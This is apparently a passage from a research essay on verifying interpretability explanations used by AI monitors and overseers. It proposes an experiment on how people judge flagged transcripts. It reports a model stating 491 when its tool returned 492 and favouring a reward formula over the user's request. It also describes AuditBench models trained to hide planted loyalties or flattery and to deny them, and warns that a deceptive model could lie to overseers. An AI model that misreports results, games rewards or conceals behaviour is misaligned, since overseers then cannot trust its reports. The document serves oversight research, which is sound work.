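More output from the same NLA is weaker evidence than it appears, because the same verbalizer explains all the neighbouring tokens and a recurring claim may only reflect its bias. Agreement with another tool means more if the tools have little in common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned some of their NLA verbalizers into activation oracles by training them to answer questions. Such an oracle could inherit the verbalizer's mistakes, so its agreement would be poor confirmation. Rewording a question also changed these oracles' scores by about 10 per cent. A sparse autoencoder is trained separately, so it is a better second source, but it reads the same activations.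 If a state responds only to artificial-looking text, both tools could lead an overseer to mistake it for suspicion of a test.

An overseer could also ask the model whether the transcript came from a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the model could work out the answer afterwards from clues it had not put together at the time, and that a deceptive model could lie.

Experiments on the model's behaviour are a better check. In one case, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it nearly always gave an even number. NLA explanations indicated that the model represented the reward internally. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in an explanation, ran both versions through the reconstructor and used the difference between the outputs to alter the model's activation. The model then gave odd numbers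 more often than it did after a random alteration. This is stronger evidence than the rabbit and mouse test, because the edit changed only the description of the reward and so could not simply have made a particular answer more likely. The experiment isn't fully independent of the NLA, since the reconstructor is half of it, but the result depended on the model's behaviour.

The best check in the same paper was a search of the training data, which required no interpretability tool. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a message written in English. NLA explanations suggested that the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. The message mentioned vodka, so the researchers replaced the word with "champagne", and the model still replied in Russian. They suspected faulty training data and later found examples in which someone had translated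 the prompt into English but left the reply in its original language. This was a good check because the examples existed regardless of the NLA's output, and the search could easily have found nothing.

### Checking the account of 491 and 492

The arithmetic case shows how an overseer can check an explanation one claim at a time. According to the NLA explanations, Opus 4.6 had worked out 491 in advance and later used that answer instead of the 492 that the rigged tool returned.

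To test this account, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature of a sparse autoencoder contributed to a particular output. It uses gradients, which measure how much a small change in one number would change another. If the account was right, features connected with 491 should have been active before the tool ran and should have contributed to the final answer. If the model had instead misread the tool's result, there would be no reason to expect those features to be active before the tool ran.

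The graph showed features for "ends with 91" active across the original problem. Both the early result and the tool's result contributed to the final answer, but the early one contributed more. The graph therefore supported the NLA's account of the timing but corrected a detail, since the model had not completely disregarded the tool's answer.

| Claim | Evidence from outside the NLA | Result |
|---|---|---|
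| The tool returned 492 and the model reported 491. | Transcript | Confirmed |
| The model worked out 491 before the tool ran. | Attribution graph | Supported |
| The model used 491 instead of the tool's answer. | Attribution graph | Partly supported, since both contributed |
| The model was not planning to deceive the user. | None | Unchecked |

The last claim matters most to an overseer. The researchers inferred it from where references to deception appeared in the explanations, so the NLA is the only evidence for it. An attribution graph also has weaknesses, since it estimates effects without changing anything in the model and relies on feature labels that may be wrong.

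Two further experiments would take fairly little work for anyone who can rerun the model. An overseer could replace the problem with one too hard for the model to solve without the tool. If the NLA's explanation is right, the model should then give the tool's figure. The original instructions also described tool outputs as hidden from the user for security reasons, which might explain why the model left the conflict out of its answer. The overseer could remove that line and check whether the answer then includes the conflict. If it does, the omission looks more like a misapplied instruction than a plan to deceive, although the experiment would not prove this.

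### A budget for 55 flags

In the transcript example, 8 of the 10 high-grade flags and 8 of the 45 low-grade flags are right. If each thorough check takes 20 minutes, checking all 55 flags would take 18 hours and 20 minutes, but an overseer with eight hours can check only 24.

| How the overseer uses the time | Checks | Real cases found, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Check every flag | 55 | 16 |
| Check flags at random | 24 | about 7 |
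| Check the high grade first, then random low-grade flags | 24 | about 10.5 |
| Check 10 high-grade flags, 10 low-grade flags and 4 unflagged transcripts | 24 | about 9.8 |

Of every 55 flags, 16 are correct, so an overseer who checks 24 at random finds about 7 real cases. If the overseer starts with the high-grade flags, the first 10 checks turn up 8 real cases. The other 14 checks go to low-grade flags, where 8 in 45 are correct, and turn up about 2.5 more.

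These figures assume that the two grades have the predictive values given, that all checks take equally long, and that overseers always recognise a real case when they check it. The last assumption is the most doubtful. If overseers recognised real cases only as often as the programmers fixed silent defects (28 of 71), the figure of 10.5 would fall to about 4. Transcripts differ from code, so this isn't a forecast, but improving the checks could matter more than improving their order.

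Checking high-grade flags first also assumes that all real cases are equally harmful. A high-grade flag is 4.5 times as likely to be right as a low-grade one. If the model in a low-grade transcript could do more than 4.5 times as much harm as the model in a high-grade one, for example because it had access to a bank account, the low-grade transcript should come first.

The overseer can save time by starting each check with the quickest step that might settle it. Suppose the first five minutes clear half of the false flags and no real ones. The overseer would then get through about 31 flags in eight hours and find nearly 12 real cases. But an overseer who uses those five minutes for a generic look at the transcript will probably clear some real cases by mistake. A display could reduce this risk by naming a specific check beside each flag, such as "rerun without the line about hidden tool outputs".

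Overseers should spend some of their checking time on transcripts that look unpromising. The low-grade flags they check should be a random sample, because checking only the most suspicious-looking ones would make the whole grade appear more reliable than it is.

Checking unflagged transcripts finds fewer real cases for the time spent than checking flagged ones, since only 4 in 945 unflagged transcripts are bad. If every day's transcripts were like these, an overseer who checked four unflagged ones a day would need about 59 working days to find one real case. They are still worth checking because the tool may start to fail. If the tool missed a new kind of misbehaviour and 5 per cent of unflagged transcripts were bad, the same four checks a day would find a case about once a week. In the last table, moving four checks a day from low-grade flags to unflagged transcripts reduces the number of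 real cases found by about 0.7 a day. A developer should schedule these checks, because the students with an extra task largely stopped checking silent cases when the choice was theirs.

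## Testing a display in an experiment with AI monitors

No published experiment has tested whether a reliability display helps people oversee AI systems with interpretability outputs. The closest is Villavicencio and colleagues' comparison of uncertainty marks for answers, steps and words. Its participants answered hard medical questions with verifiable answers, whereas overseers have to judge claims about a model's processing, which are much harder to verify. This section proposes an experiment that combines methods from existing studies and has not yet been run.

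Participants take the role of overseers. Each person reviews 24 transcripts that an AI monitor has flagged as possible misbehaviour. Most participants also see an explanation beside the flag, made up of four short claims. One of these, the central claim, concerns why the model acted as it did. For each transcript, participants choose one of three actions:

- Accept: close the case as harmless.
- Check: open further evidence, then accept or escalate.
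- Escalate: report the case as a real problem.

The monitors also state how likely it is that the model misbehaved and, separately, how likely it is that the central claim is true, then accept or reject that claim. They answer these questions before opening any evidence and again afterwards, so the researchers can separate the effect of the display from the effect of checking the evidence.

### Establishing what is true

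The researchers need to know whether the model misbehaved in each transcript and whether the explanation is faithful. No method can establish faithfulness for every claim, so the experiment should combine several partial methods and report the results of each.

The simplest method uses models that researchers have trained to hide a known fact, such as the hidden-word models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models with behaviours closer to an overseer's concerns. The researchers trained each model to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and then trained it not to admit to that behaviour. Because the planted behaviour is known, an experimenter can easily mark a claim that a model favours a particular country as right or wrong.

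But a secret loyalty won't affect every answer a model gives. The researchers should therefore give the same prompt to a copy of the model without the planted behaviour, and count a flag as right only if the two answers differ in a way that fits the loyalty. They also need models trained in different ways. In Sheshadri and colleagues' tests, an AI investigator found behaviours more easily in models trained on documents describing the behaviour than in models trained on example conversations. Tools that read or alter activations raised the investigator's success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on some of the document-trained models, but made almost no difference on those trained on conversations.

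Tests that use planted behaviours leave out problems that arise by accident, which may look quite different inside a model. Knowing what a model hides also doesn't show that a particular activation contains it.

The researchers can get explanations that are almost certainly unfaithful by taking them from the wrong activation. Dingeto uses mismatched activations to find the rebuilding score that an NLA would reach by chance. For example, the researchers could pair a transcript from a model that hides the word "tree" with an explanation from a model that hides "blue". Neither word is in the transcript, so participants can't spot the swap by reading it.

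With ordinary transcripts, a randomly swapped explanation would be too obvious because its topic wouldn't fit. Lek and colleagues use a harder comparison, taking the explanation from a closely related text with a different answer to the question that matters. In their example, Alice lends Bob a book in one sentence, and Bob lends it to Alice in the other. An experiment with AI monitors could use two versions of one task, where only one gives the model a reason to mislead its user.

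Swapping doesn't reproduce the errors that tools make when explaining the right activation, which mix true themes with invented details. The unswapped explanations can also be false, so they can't serve as examples known to be faithful.

Naturally occurring errors come closest to what overseers would see. To test claims about what causes a behaviour, the researchers could use prompt edits like those of Karvonen and colleagues, who count a claim as true if the edit changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change is 15 points or less. They leave out cases in between.

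This method tests what affects the model's behaviour, not what happens inside the model. Karvonen and colleagues also filter out unstable behaviours and edits that change several things at once, which excludes the messiest cases. NLA explanations rarely state a cause, so someone would first have to turn them into causal claims, and participants would then partly be judging that person's interpretation.

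### Separating trust in the flag from trust in the explanation

An overseer may trust the monitor but not the explanation, or the reverse. To tell these apart, the researchers should vary whether the flag is right independently of whether the explanation is faithful. Each of the four combinations accounts for 6 of the 24 transcripts. The table gives an invented example of each.

| | Faithful explanation | Unfaithful explanation |
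|---|---|---|
| The flag is right | The model recommends a poor supplier out of a planted loyalty, and the explanation names the loyalty. | The model recommends a poor supplier out of a planted loyalty, but the explanation reports a wish to flatter the user. |
| The flag is wrong | The model writes a leaflet about avoiding fraud, and the explanation correctly reports that it is processing ideas about fraud. | The model compares suppliers fairly, but the explanation reports a loyalty it doesn't have. |

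All four explanations in the table sound suspicious, but half of the explanations in each combination should sound harmless, so that participants cannot tell from how an explanation sounds whether it is faithful. If every unfaithful explanation contradicted a correct flag, for example, a participant who simply believed the monitor would seem good at recognising unfaithful explanations.

With this arrangement, participants who trust only the monitor will escalate about equally often whatever the explanation says. Those who trust only the explanation will escalate when it sounds suspicious, including in the fraud leaflet case, where the explanation is faithful but the model has done nothing wrong.

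### Five displays

The researchers assign each participant to one of five groups at random.

| Group | What participants see | What the group helps to test |
|---|---|---|
| Flag only | The transcript and the flag | How well people do without an explanation |
| Explanation | The same, plus four claims | Whether the explanation informs people or only persuades them |
| Overall figure | The same, plus "about 50 in 100 explanations from this tool are right" | Whether a general warning is enough |
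| Graded claims | The same, plus "stronger" or "weaker" beside each claim | Whether people benefit from knowing which claims to doubt |
| Shuffled grades | The same marks, placed on claims at random | Whether the marks have an effect even when they carry no information |

Of the 24 central claims, 12 are graded "stronger" and 12 "weaker". Nine of the stronger claims are true, but only three of the weaker ones are. The grades are therefore useful, but they are misleading for 6 of the 24 claims.

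The researchers should shuffle the grades across all the explanations. If they shuffled grades only within each explanation, an explanation with three "weaker" marks would keep all three, and participants could still use the number of marks as a warning about the whole explanation. After a full shuffle, a central claim is true about half the time, whatever its grade.

Both graded groups need to receive the same description of the grades, or their expectations would differ. This description is false for the shuffled group, so an ethics committee would have to approve the deception, and the researchers would have to explain it to participants afterwards.

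### Why shuffled grades are needed

Any mark of doubt may make people more cautious, so that they accept fewer unfaithful explanations but also fewer faithful ones. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compared three interventions of this sort: a disclaimer, highlighting on uncertain words, and an answer given only implicitly. According to Palod and colleagues, the interventions reduced over-reliance on the AI but did not lead people to rely on it more appropriately.

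The next table shows invented results in which the graded and shuffled groups are equally good at rejecting unfaithful explanations. Here *d′* measures how well people tell faithful explanations from unfaithful ones, and *c* measures their bias, which is negative when they lean towards accepting explanations.

| Group | Faithful accepted | Unfaithful accepted | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 75% | 45% | 0.80 | −0.27 |
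| Graded claims | 72% | 30% | 1.11 | −0.03 |
| Shuffled grades | 61% | 30% | 0.80 | 0.12 |

People with shuffled grades are no better at telling the explanations apart than people with no grades, and are only more reluctant to accept any explanation. Measuring only how often people accept unfaithful explanations would therefore make both kinds of grades look successful.

Grades could raise *d′* simply by prompting people to read more carefully, even if the grades were uninformative. If shuffled grades also raised *d′* to 1.11, the benefit would come from this extra attention, and a developer might achieve it with a simple reminder. Only the difference between the graded and shuffled groups measures what people gain from having the grades on the right claims.

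Even uninformative marks are likely to have an effect. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to identify fake hotel reviews with help from an AI model. Highlighting the words that had influenced the model raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points. Highlighting random words raised it by 7, and the uncertainty ranges of the two estimates overlapped. Without the random highlighting for comparison, readers would naturally have credited the whole 10 points to the explanation.

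In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) gave AI readers written explanations of a model's forecasts of household energy use. The explanations made the readers more confident but no more accurate on any of five tasks. A comparison with placebo text indicated that the readers gained confidence from the presence of text, not from its content.

### Measuring decisions and workload

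The main measure of oversight is joint sensitivity, which describes how well the monitor and the person together separate real problems from harmless cases. Let *H* be the share of all real problems that a person finally escalates, and *F* the share of all harmless cases that a person escalates. The function *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

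*c* = −½ · (*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*))

A higher *d′* means better separation, and a positive *c* means a bias against escalation. The same formulas apply to explanations, where *H* is the share of faithful explanations that overseers accept and *F* is the share of unfaithful ones they accept.

Suppose a monitor, like the tool in the transcript example, flags 80 per cent of transcripts with real problems and 4 per cent of harmless ones. A reviewer then escalates 75 per cent of the correct flags and 20 per cent of the false ones. Together they escalate 60 per cent of the transcripts with real problems and 0.8 per cent of the harmless ones. If 2 per cent of all transcripts have real problems, about 60 per cent of the escalated transcripts do, compared with 29 per cent of the flagged ones.

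*d′* has risen only from 2.59 to 2.66, although the improvement looks large. With a stricter threshold, the monitor alone could have caught about 57 per cent of real problems at the same false alarm rate. A display should therefore get credit for improving joint sensitivity, not merely because it raises the share of escalated cases that are real.

Each person sees 12 faithful and 12 unfaithful explanations, so someone may accept all or none of one kind, which makes *z* infinite. A common correction is to add 0.5 to the number accepted and 1 to the total before calculating the share.

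The Brier score measures how good people's stated probabilities are:

Brier score = (1 / *N*) · Σ (*p*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)²

*p*ᵢ is the stated probability that claim *i* is true, and *o*ᵢ is 1 if it is true and 0 if it isn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. Giving a false claim a probability of 90 per cent produces a squared error of 0.81, compared with 0.36 for a probability of 60 per cent. The researchers should calculate a separate Brier score for the flags, since people may judge the claims well and the flags badly, or the reverse.

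The remaining measures are simpler.

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Overtrust | Unfaithful explanations accepted / all unfaithful explanations |
| Undertrust | Faithful explanations rejected / all faithful explanations |
| Frequency of checks | Transcripts with at least one check / all transcripts |
| Quality of checks | Checks that could settle the question / all checks |
| Time | Median seconds per transcript, including checks |
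| Other work | Score on a second task during the review / score on that task alone |
| Workload | Sum of the six NASA-TLX ratings / 6 |

Unlike Palod and colleagues' measure of false trust, overtrust here doesn't depend on how many right answers a person accepts.

Dissanayake and colleagues found that many checks are too generic to reveal a problem, so counting checks isn't enough. The experiment should offer both generic checks and checks that could settle the question. In the supplier case, a rerun with the suppliers' names swapped could expose the loyalty, but a search of the transcript for the word "loyalty" could not. The researchers should run every check in advance so that all participants get the same results.

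The second task could be sorting routine support requests that arrive during the review. NASA-TLX is a questionnaire for measuring workload. People rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how poorly they think they performed, usually on scales from 0 to 100. Self-ratings alone would be a weak basis for choosing a display, because a display can feel easy when it discourages people from checking.

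### Comparing people with an ideal reader

If grades produce little improvement, people may have used them badly, or the grades may have contained little useful information. To tell these apart, the researchers can calculate how well an ideal reader would do. This reader knows how often each grade is right and always chooses the action with the best expected result. In the framework that Guo and colleagues used for the hotel reviews, the ideal reader's average score with information *V* is

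*R*(*V*) = E[ max over *a* of E( *u*(*a*, *s*) | *V* ) ]

Here *a* is the action, *s* is the true state, *u* is the number of points for that combination, and E is the average. Without the information, the ideal reader does best by choosing the same action in every case, which scores *R*(∅). The difference, Δ = *R*(*V*) − *R*(∅), is the most the information could be worth.

Suppose people in the experiment earn one point for each correct decision to accept or reject a central claim. An ideal reader without grades can accept everything and get 12 of 24 right. With grades, the reader accepts the 12 stronger claims and rejects the 12 weaker ones, getting 9 right in each group and 18 in total. The grades therefore help the reader make at most 6 more correct decisions, while shuffled grades don't help at all.

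This calculation can reveal a badly designed task before anyone takes part. If the penalty for closing a real problem were 20 times the penalty for a needless escalation, and half the flags were right, the best strategy would usually be to escalate everything. Even an excellent display could then barely improve decisions. The main experiment should penalize the two errors equally.

The ideal reader also helps to explain why a person falls short. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, divide the loss into two parts:

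reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ᵐ) / Δ

discrimination loss = (*R*ᵐ − *B*) / Δ

*B* is the person's own score, and *R*ᵐ is the best possible score for somebody who accepts the same number of claims. For example, a participant who accepts 10 of the stronger claims and 6 of the weaker ones makes 14 correct decisions on average. An ideal reader who had to accept 16 claims would accept all 12 stronger ones and 4 weaker ones, and would average 16 correct decisions.

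The participant therefore loses 2 correct decisions by accepting too many claims (the reliance loss) and another 2 by choosing the wrong ones to accept (the discrimination loss). Each loss is one third of the 6 available. A reminder of how often explanations are wrong might reduce the reliance loss, but it would do little for the discrimination loss. To reduce that, people would have to pay more attention to the individual grades.

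Participants can also read the transcript, so some may beat a reader who sees only grades. Including the full transcript in the benchmark is difficult because every transcript is unique, and a statistical model could memorise the answers. Guo, Ustun and Hullman avoid this by sorting similar cases into groups and testing the result on new cases.

Grades may also repeat what people have already worked out. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, measure the value of new information beyond people's own decisions *D*:

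added value = *R*(*D* and *V*) − *R*(*D*)

Researchers can use the decisions of the group that sees explanations without grades as *D*. If those participants already reject nearly all the claims graded "weaker", showing the grades would add little. Researchers could check this with a small pilot before recruiting the groups that see grades.

### How many participants

The required number of people depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. Suppose this is a fall in overtrust from 45 to 30 per cent. For a standard test with a 5 per cent risk of a false positive and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, the number of independent judgements per group is

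*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

With *p*₁ at 0.45 and *p*₂ at 0.30, this is 7.85 × 0.4575 / 0.0225, or about 160 judgements of unfaithful explanations.

One person's judgements are correlated, because some people accept nearly everything. If each person gives *m* judgements with a correlation of *r* between them, the number of judgements needed is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1) · *r*. With 12 judgements per person and a correlation of 0.2, this factor is 3.2, so each group needs 512 judgements, or about 43 people.

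Villavicencio and colleagues assumed the same correlation and arrived at a minimum of 45 people per group. They also assumed a similar effect, with an odds ratio of 2.0 compared with 1.9 for a fall from 45 to 30 per cent.

Lengthening sessions to include 24 unfaithful explanations per person would only reduce the number of people needed in each group from 43 to 38. A stronger correlation of 0.4 would raise the number from 43 to 72, so a pilot with people should measure the correlation first.

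Comparing the real grades with shuffled ones requires a larger sample, because both may reduce overtrust. To detect the difference between a *d′* of 1.11 and 0.80, each group would need about 590 independent judgements of faithful explanations and as many of unfaithful ones. With the same correction, that is about 157 people per group. This estimate is probably too high, because a person's general tendency to accept explanations affects both kinds of judgement and partly cancels out in *d′*.

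The researchers could put 157 people in each of these two groups and 43 in each of the other three, for a total of 443. Villavicencio and colleagues excluded 83 of 275 people for failing screening or attention checks. At that rate, the researchers would have to recruit about 635 people to end up with 443.

More participants can't compensate for too few transcripts. If everyone saw the same 24, one unusually convincing explanation could affect the result. Each person should see a different selection from a pool of a few hundred, and each transcript should appear with each of the five displays. The analysis can then allow for differences among people and among transcripts, as Villavicencio and colleagues did for people and questions.

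### Making the test more realistic

In the main experiment, half the flags are right, a far higher share than an overseer might see. But at a base rate of 2 per cent, a person would have to review 600 transcripts to see 12 real problems. A follow-up could use only flagged transcripts, with 29 per cent of the flags correct. A participant would then see 12 real problems in about 41 transcripts, which is manageable in two sessions. The researchers should tell participants the true rate beforehand. They should also recalculate the ideal reader's score, because the best action may change.

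Such a follow-up still couldn't show how a display affects people's vigilance over unflagged transcripts. There are only 4 real problems among the 945 unflagged transcripts, so an experiment of ordinary length could measure how often people look at them, but not how many problems people catch.

Overseers rarely find out whether a claim about a model's processing was true, so the main session should give no feedback. In a second session, half of each group could be told after every case whether the claim was true. With this feedback, people with useful grades should get better at using them, and people with shuffled grades should start to ignore them. If grades help only people who get feedback, that benefit would not apply to most oversight.

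Practice has a similar effect. Before the main session, everybody should complete a few cases with answers and pass a short test on what the grades mean. Dingeto's artificial stories would suit this stage because the researchers know exactly what they contain. If the researchers take the activation before a story mentions a detail, a claim about that detail can only be a guess. They should also compare results on the first eight transcripts of the main session with results on the last eight, to see whether the benefit fades as people get used to the marks.

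Most participants will probably be members of the public, and experienced reviewers may behave differently. They could make better use of the checks, or rely on habits that don't suit interpretability outputs. At least one additional group should be people who review AI transcripts for work. AuditBench's models are public, so these reviewers might recognise the behaviours in them, and the researchers should plant new behaviours for this group. Palod and colleagues asked participants how familiar they were with each problem before showing the AI's answer, and a similar question would help here.

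Grades in real use will often be wrong. Shuffled grades are an extreme case, because they don't separate true claims from false ones at all. A more likely fault is that the grades still rank the claims correctly but overstate how reliable they are. Another version of the experiment could label stronger claims as right 90 times in 100 and weaker ones as right 60 times, when the true figures are still 75 and 25. Anyone who believed these labels would accept every claim and lose the 6 extra correct decisions.

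Some errors are also especially likely to get a high grade. *SpanUQ* (2026), which introduces a method for marking doubtful passages in AI-written text, warns that consistency-based scores show the least uncertainty when a model keeps repeating the same mistake. The three false claims with a "stronger" grade represent such errors. The researchers should compare how often people accept these claims with and without the grade, since an average over all claims could hide the harm.

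The same paper warns that readers may assume someone has checked any unmarked text, so every claim in the main experiment should have a grade. A later version could replace some grades with "not measured" to test whether people read that label as "probably false", as "probably fine" or as a reason to check.

### AI models as pilot readers

Before paying hundreds of people, the researchers could run the experiment on AI models to find mistakes in the materials cheaply. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes using simulated participants to learn whether people from different backgrounds would interpret a question as intended. AI readers could also test whether the explanations contain recoverable information. Guo, Ustun and Hullman had a language model judge from a few internal features whether another model had learned from toxic comments. Five features raised the judge's accuracy by only 4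 percentage points, much less than an ideal reader could have gained.

AI readers may sometimes put displays in the right order even when their average scores are wrong. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, compare this to two inaccurate thermometers that still agree on which of two rooms is warmer. If μ is people's average score with a display and ε is the AI readers' error, the order of displays *i* and *j* is certain to survive when

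|εᵢ − εⱼ| < |μᵢ − μⱼ|

The errors can be large, as long as they are similar for both displays. Kenny and colleagues tested 14 AI models on adaptations of five studies with people. In the study on improving a model, the differences between displays were small. The results for 12 of the 14 AI models tended towards the same order of displays as the results for people, but the evidence for agreement was clear for only five of the models. Kenny and colleagues recommend using AI readers to supplement user tests, not replace them.

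*Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) gives a stronger reason for caution. In the original study, people saw the beginning of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. In one of Wang and Hu's tests, even the AI stand-in with the smallest error missed the rates at which people relied on the AI by an average of 22.5 percentage points. Its estimates of the differences between subjects, such as mathematics and law, were off by 8.3 points, while assuming no differences would have been off by only 4.6.

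Another model put the human rates in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.87, but was off by 30.9 points on their levels. The smallest model looked up every answer in the main test, so no change to a display could have affected its decisions.

Errors of this size would be a serious problem when comparing the graded and shuffled-grades groups. In the invented results, those groups differ by 11 points in how often they accept faithful explanations, but they accept unfaithful ones at the same rate. An AI reader could easily get such a pattern wrong.

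AI readers also don't get tired or skip a check because another task is waiting, so their NASA-TLX workload ratings would mean nothing. Sampling one model a thousand times doesn't reproduce the differences between a thousand people. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) points out that a claim about people requires evidence that the AI participants behave like them, and that the AI participants' behaviour can change with the wording of a prompt or the order of the options. A good pilot result is therefore a reason to run the experiment with people, but a poor one isn't enough to abandon a display.

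### Results that would count against grades

The researchers should decide before the experiment which results would lead them to reject graded displays. Otherwise, with so many measures, they could almost certainly find one that favoured the grades. Any of these results would be a strong reason not to use them:

- People tell faithful explanations from unfaithful ones no better with real grades than with shuffled ones.
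- Overtrust falls, but undertrust rises enough to cancel the benefit.
- People judge explanations better, but joint sensitivity doesn't improve, so they catch no more real problems at the same false alarm rate.
- People make fewer useful checks and miss more real problems as a result.
- People accept false claims with a "stronger" grade so much more often that this outweighs the gains elsewhere.

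A simpler display could also do as well or better. If the overall figure worked as well as the grades, a developer could skip estimating the reliability of each claim. If people who saw only the flag made the best decisions, the explanation would be making decisions worse, and improving its grades would be the wrong response.

A small experiment can miss a real effect, so a difference that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that grades are useless. Lukassen and colleagues therefore choose in advance a range of effects too small to matter, with odds ratios from 0.84 to 1.20. If overtrust were 30 per cent with shuffled grades, that range would correspond to overtrust of about 26 to 34 per cent in the graded group. The researchers could conclude that the grades made no practical difference to overtrust only if nearly all plausible values for the graded group fell within that range.
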